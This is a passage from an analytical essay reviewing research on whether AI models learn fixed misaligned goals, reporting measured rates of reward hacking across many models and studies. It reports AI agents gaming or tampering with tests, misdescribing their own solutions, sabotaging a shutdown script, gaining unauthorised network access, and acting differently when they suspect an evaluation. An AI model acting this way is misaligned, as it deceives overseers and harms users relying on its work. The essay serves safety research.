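So the plans help to cause the behaviour. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found the same on much harder levels, where a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Their edits seemed to work only when the new direction would not leave a box stuck. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A system that merely replayed stored moves probably would not recover like this. But the researchers suspect that their edits also left contradictory information elsewhere in the network, which would make it easier to restore the old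 plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels store the planned moves in each direction. The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can develop. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold plans lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent.

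The network is a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, only if it compares plans by how well they score. In their 2024 work, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. Its goal may be built into the rule that routes start at targets, in which case there is no separately stored goal that someone could read or replace.

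The Sokoban networks are good evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce planning towards an outcome. Because nobody trained them with two goals that coincided, they provide no evidence that the outcome will be a proxy. A useful experiment would combine the two designs by making every target red in training, then testing the network on levels with red squares that aren't targets to see where its planned routes end.

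### Consistent and inconsistent errors

For large language models, nobody has decoded plans in comparable detail, so researchers have measured consistency from the outside. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reasoned that a model with a stable wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model without one should go wrong in a different way each time. They asked models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

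error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and 1 means all of its error comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that this comparison doesn't settle the conclusion. But Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the *same* science questions and software tasks. The longer attempts were clearly more inconsistent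 and about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the inconsistent share of errors stayed level or rose, and the researchers describe the trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

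Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure of coherence can't support a conclusion that strong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock would score as perfectly coherent. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the Hot Mess paper's authors agreed that some of its writing overstated the implications for alignment.

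The measure can also give a higher score to a model that deviates less often from its usual answers. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that on multiple-choice questions the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer two questions ten times each. The weaker model gets the first question right eight times and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Only 2 of its 12 wrong answers differ from its most common answer, so it scores about 17 percent. The stronger model always gets the first question right and gets the second right nine times. Its one wrong answer differs from its most common answer, so it scores about 100 percent, although it deviated half as often.

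Graham and colleagues applied four measures that are more conventional, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families, so the evidence that larger models are less consistent is weak. The finding about long reasoning is stronger, because accuracy was similar in the long and short attempts and can't explain the difference.

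Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched what people intended. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, its mismatch with what people intended would come to account for most of the remaining error as capability grows. This is the most important limitation for the claim about proxies, because it means we can learn little from their experiments about a capable model with a flawed grader.

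Graham and colleagues also ran their own test. They point out that a coherent agent may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care, so they wrote 175 clear questions that either concern important matters or have an obviously good answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

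Models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Researchers use models like these to study emergent misalignment, but calling them agents with a hidden evil goal overstates how coherent they are. Released models state far more consistent positions, but they may still behave inconsistently when they have a chance to cheat.

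### How much a sentence can change

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

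The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every condition. Much of the difference in cheating came from one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents saw no teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The table shows how three models behaved when that sentence was present and the number of accepted cheats they could see varied.

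| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That counts against a general law. However, Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

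These swings don't by themselves rule out a fixed goal. An agent that always wanted its work accepted might behave honestly until it learned that acceptance depended on the visible tests. That would explain why copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 percent is still a lot for a cheat that the system had penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 cheated anyway. Some of this is probably imitation, since the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest attempt had passed.

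The habit of cheating also depended mostly on the conversation and not on a lasting goal. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

Rewording the prompt has similar effects on a single agent. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, devised a test in which a model has to beat a much stronger chess engine and can access the files that run the game. In one adaptation, o3 cheated or tried to in 72 percent of runs. The rate was 12 percent when the prompt added "Please don't cheat" and 76 percent when it asked o3 to win at all costs. The corresponding figures for o1-preview were 16, 0 and 41 percent. Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect when the task was to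 speed up a training script. It cheated in nearly every run of that task unless the prompt gave copying the reference solution as an example of cheating.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of these effects. Graham and colleagues describe a case in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks. The resistance, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. A model can resolve an unclear instruction in different ways without having a hidden goal.

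Some evidence does suggest a more stable objective. In a toy task that contained a stray hint about what the grader rewarded, the late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, however the instructions were worded. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. The wording still affected how often it followed the hint, but less than it had earlier in training.

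### A fixed goal, a bundle of habits or a role

If a network has a fixed wrong goal, more training against the same proxy should make its misbehaviour more uniform across prompts. More capability should make the network better at reaching that goal in ways nobody intended, and the theorems about maximising agents would apply to it. The late o3 checkpoint is the best evidence for such a goal among language models, and the Sokoban networks show that training can produce the planning needed to pursue one. Vaid's results are hard to reconcile with a fixed goal unless it is something like having one's work accepted, and even that doesn't explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

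The maze network looks more like a bundle of habits, which is close to Turner's picture. More training would then strengthen whichever habits earn reward in the situations it covers. In new situations the habits could conflict, so the network might fail often without pursuing any one outcome. More capability would make each habit more effective but would not turn it into a goal that the network pursues to the extreme. However, further training might replace separate habits with coordinated behaviour. In Sokoban, a push that helps one box can make the level unsolvable, so training favours a network that coordinates its moves over one with isolated habits. Long tasks with a single score at the end could favour coordination in language models too.

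A language model might also behave like whatever kind of agent its context implies, so that the same weights produce a careful engineer in one conversation and a cheat in another. This fits both the effects of the acceptance sentence and inoculation prompting, where permission to cheat changed what models learned from cheating. If so, heavier training against flawed graders should make the cheating role easier to trigger. Many copies of a model could also misbehave together, because they would respond to the same cue. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A cue can also reduce cheating. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, one honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18.

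The idea that models take on roles seems to fit current language models best, though the o3 run suggests that long reinforcement learning can make behaviour less dependent on context. Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints from a training run with flawed graders and measuring how often each checkpoint cheats under several dozen wordings of the same tasks. If a fixed goal is forming, the average rate of cheating should rise and the differences between wordings should shrink. If the model is taking on roles, the average may rise but the differences should remain large. If it is acquiring habits, cheating should increase mainly on tasks that resemble the training tasks.

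## Recorded cases and measured rates in released models

Only developers can save checkpoints from their own training runs, but anyone can study a released model. Some people have collected cases in which a model gamed its task, and others have run models on the same tasks many times and counted how often the models gamed them.

### Collections of cases

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep the best-known list of cases of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. In 2020 the list had about 60 entries, including OpenAI's boat-racing agent. Most involved games, simulated robots or evolved programs. Readers can submit new cases.

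Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a newer and much larger collection, with 3,607 complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted the complaints into 14 categories, and a complaint can belong to several. The site warns that the reports are unverified. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe severe harm.

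Of the complaints, 217 (6.0 percent) are labeled "reward hacking". The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43.4 percent. Yet an essay with the same title says the project compiled over three thousand examples of reward hacking. The essay counts overeagerness in the same family as reward hacking, on the theory that reinforcement learning taught agents that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a safeguard.

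That theory may explain some of the complaints. But when a user reports that an agent deleted files, the report rarely shows whether the agent was following a habit from training, misread the request or just made a mistake. Even with the two other labels closest to gaming a grader, "metric spoofing" and "test tampering", the total is at most 349 complaints, less than 10 percent. The essay's larger figure depends on assuming the theory that the complaints are supposed to support.

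### Out of how many?

The 6.0 percent is a share of complaints, not of the times people used an agent. If the 217 cases came from 100,000 uses, the rate would be about 0.2 percent. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in five million. Nobody knows which is closer, or how many cases users missed. The proportions between the categories are also unreliable, because users will probably complain about losing a week's work but may never find out that an agent faked a result.

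A growing list doesn't show a growing problem either. If complaints double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

A rate is informative only if it is calculated from the relevant set of uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations where the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as serious.

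That is one incident per 120 million transcripts in the wide search, but about one per 47,000 in the narrow one. The narrow figure is more informative because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. The rate can be far higher in a single evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with internet access deliberately enabled. The threshold for counting an incident may have been lower there, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between one in 47,000 and about one in five.

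Testers can still use collections of recorded cases to learn what to look for. But to establish a general law, we would also need cases where a system optimised hard for an imperfect proxy and nothing went wrong, and nobody submits those to the collections.

### A pressure that other forces can contain

Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza argued in 2023 that proxy failure is an inherent risk in all goal-oriented systems, not just AI, and also asked what stops it. Braganza explains the argument in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023).

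Their cases come from several fields. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid people to kill rats and accepted the tails as proof. People began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and some set up rat farms. In biology, peahens may have preferred large tails at first because a large tail was a useful sign of a healthy male. The preference then set off an arms race in which tails kept growing.

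But according to Braganza, the peacock's tail stopped growing when the disadvantages of a larger tail outweighed the advantage in mating. Competition limits companies in a similar way, since a firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products will go out of business. John and colleagues conclude that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal but doesn't necessarily make the proxy useless.

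These containing forces can be imperfect too. Profit is a proxy for welfare, so a company can lose money by making bad products but still profit from polluting. People often respond by adding a measure for whatever the first one missed, and then another, a pattern researchers call the "proxy treadmill". Braganza thinks some of this is inevitable.

John and colleagues also started from known failures, so their work can't show how common failure is. It is useful here mainly because it distinguishes a general pressure toward failure from failure itself. Every system can be under that pressure even if most don't fail.

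AI developers have a commercial reason to limit cheating, because customers dislike models that fake their results. This pressure works best on cheating that customers can see. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training discourages cheating in general but also favours the kinds the monitor misses.

On this account, rates of cheating should vary a lot between models, depending on how their developers trained them. If divergence were a uniform law, models of similar ability should cheat at similar rates, and more capable models should cheat more often.

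### One model, many rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first careful counts in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The report counts attempts to get a higher score by changing the tests or scoring code, finding an existing answer or exploiting another loophole. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the behaviour was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate above 30 percent.

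Other tests of o3 gave different results again. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of runs in Palisade Research's original chess experiment. The table lists these figures with the one from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark.

| Test | Runs in which o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| HCAST (METR) | 0.7% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, standard tasks (Thaman) | 11.8% |
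| RE-Bench (METR) | over 30% |
| Unwinnable chess (Palisade Research) | 88% |
| One RE-Bench task (METR) | 100% |

The tests used somewhat different versions of o3 and different definitions of cheating, but the model's opportunities to cheat probably affected the rates more. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that it ran the model with different supporting software. In the chess game, the model could not win by playing honestly.

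How often o3 cheats depends on the test, so a writer can make the model look almost honest or thoroughly dishonest by choosing which test to cite. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. That is a real measurement, but a list of striking cases doesn't show how often the model cheats in general.

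Small changes to a prompt also affect the results, as they did when o3 played the adapted chess game. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which reports that test, concludes that these evaluations are noisy and easy to game.

METR's counts of cheating are probably too low. It used two methods to find cheating, inspecting unusually high scores and asking another model to review transcripts, and compared them on runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, transcript review alone found two more, and score inspection alone found one more. If the two methods miss cases independently, the likely total is about six (3 × 4 ÷ 2), one more than the five METR knew about. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total could be higher because a well-hidden cheat might escape both methods.

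### Models that knew what users wanted

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, o3 could often identify what users wanted. When METR asked it whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all 10 times. In another test, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even after METR told it that its work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR warns that the scenario was contrived and that the model may have recognised this.

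People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

The ten "no" answers are good evidence against the view that models cheat only because they misunderstand the request. They are weaker evidence that o3 considered the user's wishes and overrode them, because METR asked after the model had made its plan. A person who takes a shortcut out of habit might also admit, when asked, that their boss didn't want it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably described its cheating as acceptable.

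Asking a model about its behaviour is therefore an unreliable way to detect cheating, and this is also true of more recent models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

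### Five models on the same tasks

AISI's study allows a fairer comparison because every model faced the same kind of test. Each had to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a simulated computer network within set limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke an explicit rule or acted outside the task's scope to take a shortcut. It counted failed attempts too, and did not prompt any model to cheat.

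Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, which come from 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but models with similar rates may be ranked in the wrong order. AISI used another model to find the cheating and treats the figures as lower bounds.

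All five models cheated sometimes, which is the best support in these studies for a general tendency. But AISI found no clear trend with capability, though five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest one. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US standards agency NIST, describes an experiment with versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases and, unlike in the earlier finding, more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible. Greater ability makes it easier to find a way round the rules, but it also makes cheating less necessary when an honest solution exists. These benchmarks had no honest solution, so greater ability could only make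 cheating easier.

A misconfiguration made one of AISI's own evaluations impossible to complete. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage.

These studies also define cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman count any solution the evaluator did not intend as cheating, whether or not the model broke a rule or could have known better. This definition works for checking whether a test measures ability properly. It is less useful for finding out what a model pursues, because a model that honestly solves a badly written task can be counted as cheating.

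### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, tested 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks for the reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The scenarios are private, so developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that they cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

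The benchmark's broad definition of reward hacking covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows 8 of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
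| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios. Small differences in the table mean little because there are only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model could average about 4 percent by cheating rarely in every scenario, or by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others. The second kind of model would be much more dangerous for anyone whose work resembled that scenario.

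Still, sampling error can't explain a range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. Rates also differ greatly between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than a third as high as Opus 5. The strongest models are at the top of this table, which they should not be if capability by itself widened the gap between what models do and what users want.

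Training is the most obvious explanation, and it fits EleutherAI's finding that the same examples of cheating led one model family to exploit new flaws but had almost no such effect on another. But a strong model may also cheat rarely because it can easily find the honest solution. All the models Thaman tested took shortcuts at least as often on harder tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate might rise if Gray Swan made its scenarios harder. Comparing models only on tasks that each can solve honestly about half the time would help separate the two explanations.

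Even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating. If people gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks a day like Gray Swan's, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases a day. That matters for safety, but it is a separate question from whether models inevitably learn a goal substantially different from the intended one.

Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

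### Models that recognise a test

The low rates may also be misleading because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more specific measure from Anthropic's own audits, which examined the models' internal activity as well as their words. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 32 percent of Opus 5's, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate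 of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a closely related model, using a honeypot in which Claude models tended to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative.

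The same researcher ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with a loophole that nobody had planted, and peralice had the impression that it exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Some of its apparently honest runs also contained false descriptions of its own solutions, which peralice had at first mistaken for grading errors.

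*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking, so it plants loopholes whose use a program can detect automatically. This makes the counts more reliable, but a model may find it easier to recognise a planted loophole as a test. Natural loopholes are more realistic, but it is harder to tell when a model has used one.

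Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Perhaps a model behaves better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

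Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI, which both investigated, disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Both explanations could be true, and a test that the newer models recognise can't settle the question.

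A rough calculation suggests that test awareness could make the best models in Gray Swan's results look several times more honest than they are. For all the models to have the same underlying rate, though, its effect would have to be far larger than peralice measured. In peralice's honeypot, telling Fable 5.2 about the test cut its cheating to about a fifth. Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, with the same effect, and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised none of them. Without test awareness, Fable 5.2's rate would then be about 20 percent instead of 4.1, still only a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8. The same correction would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's rate to about 4 percent.
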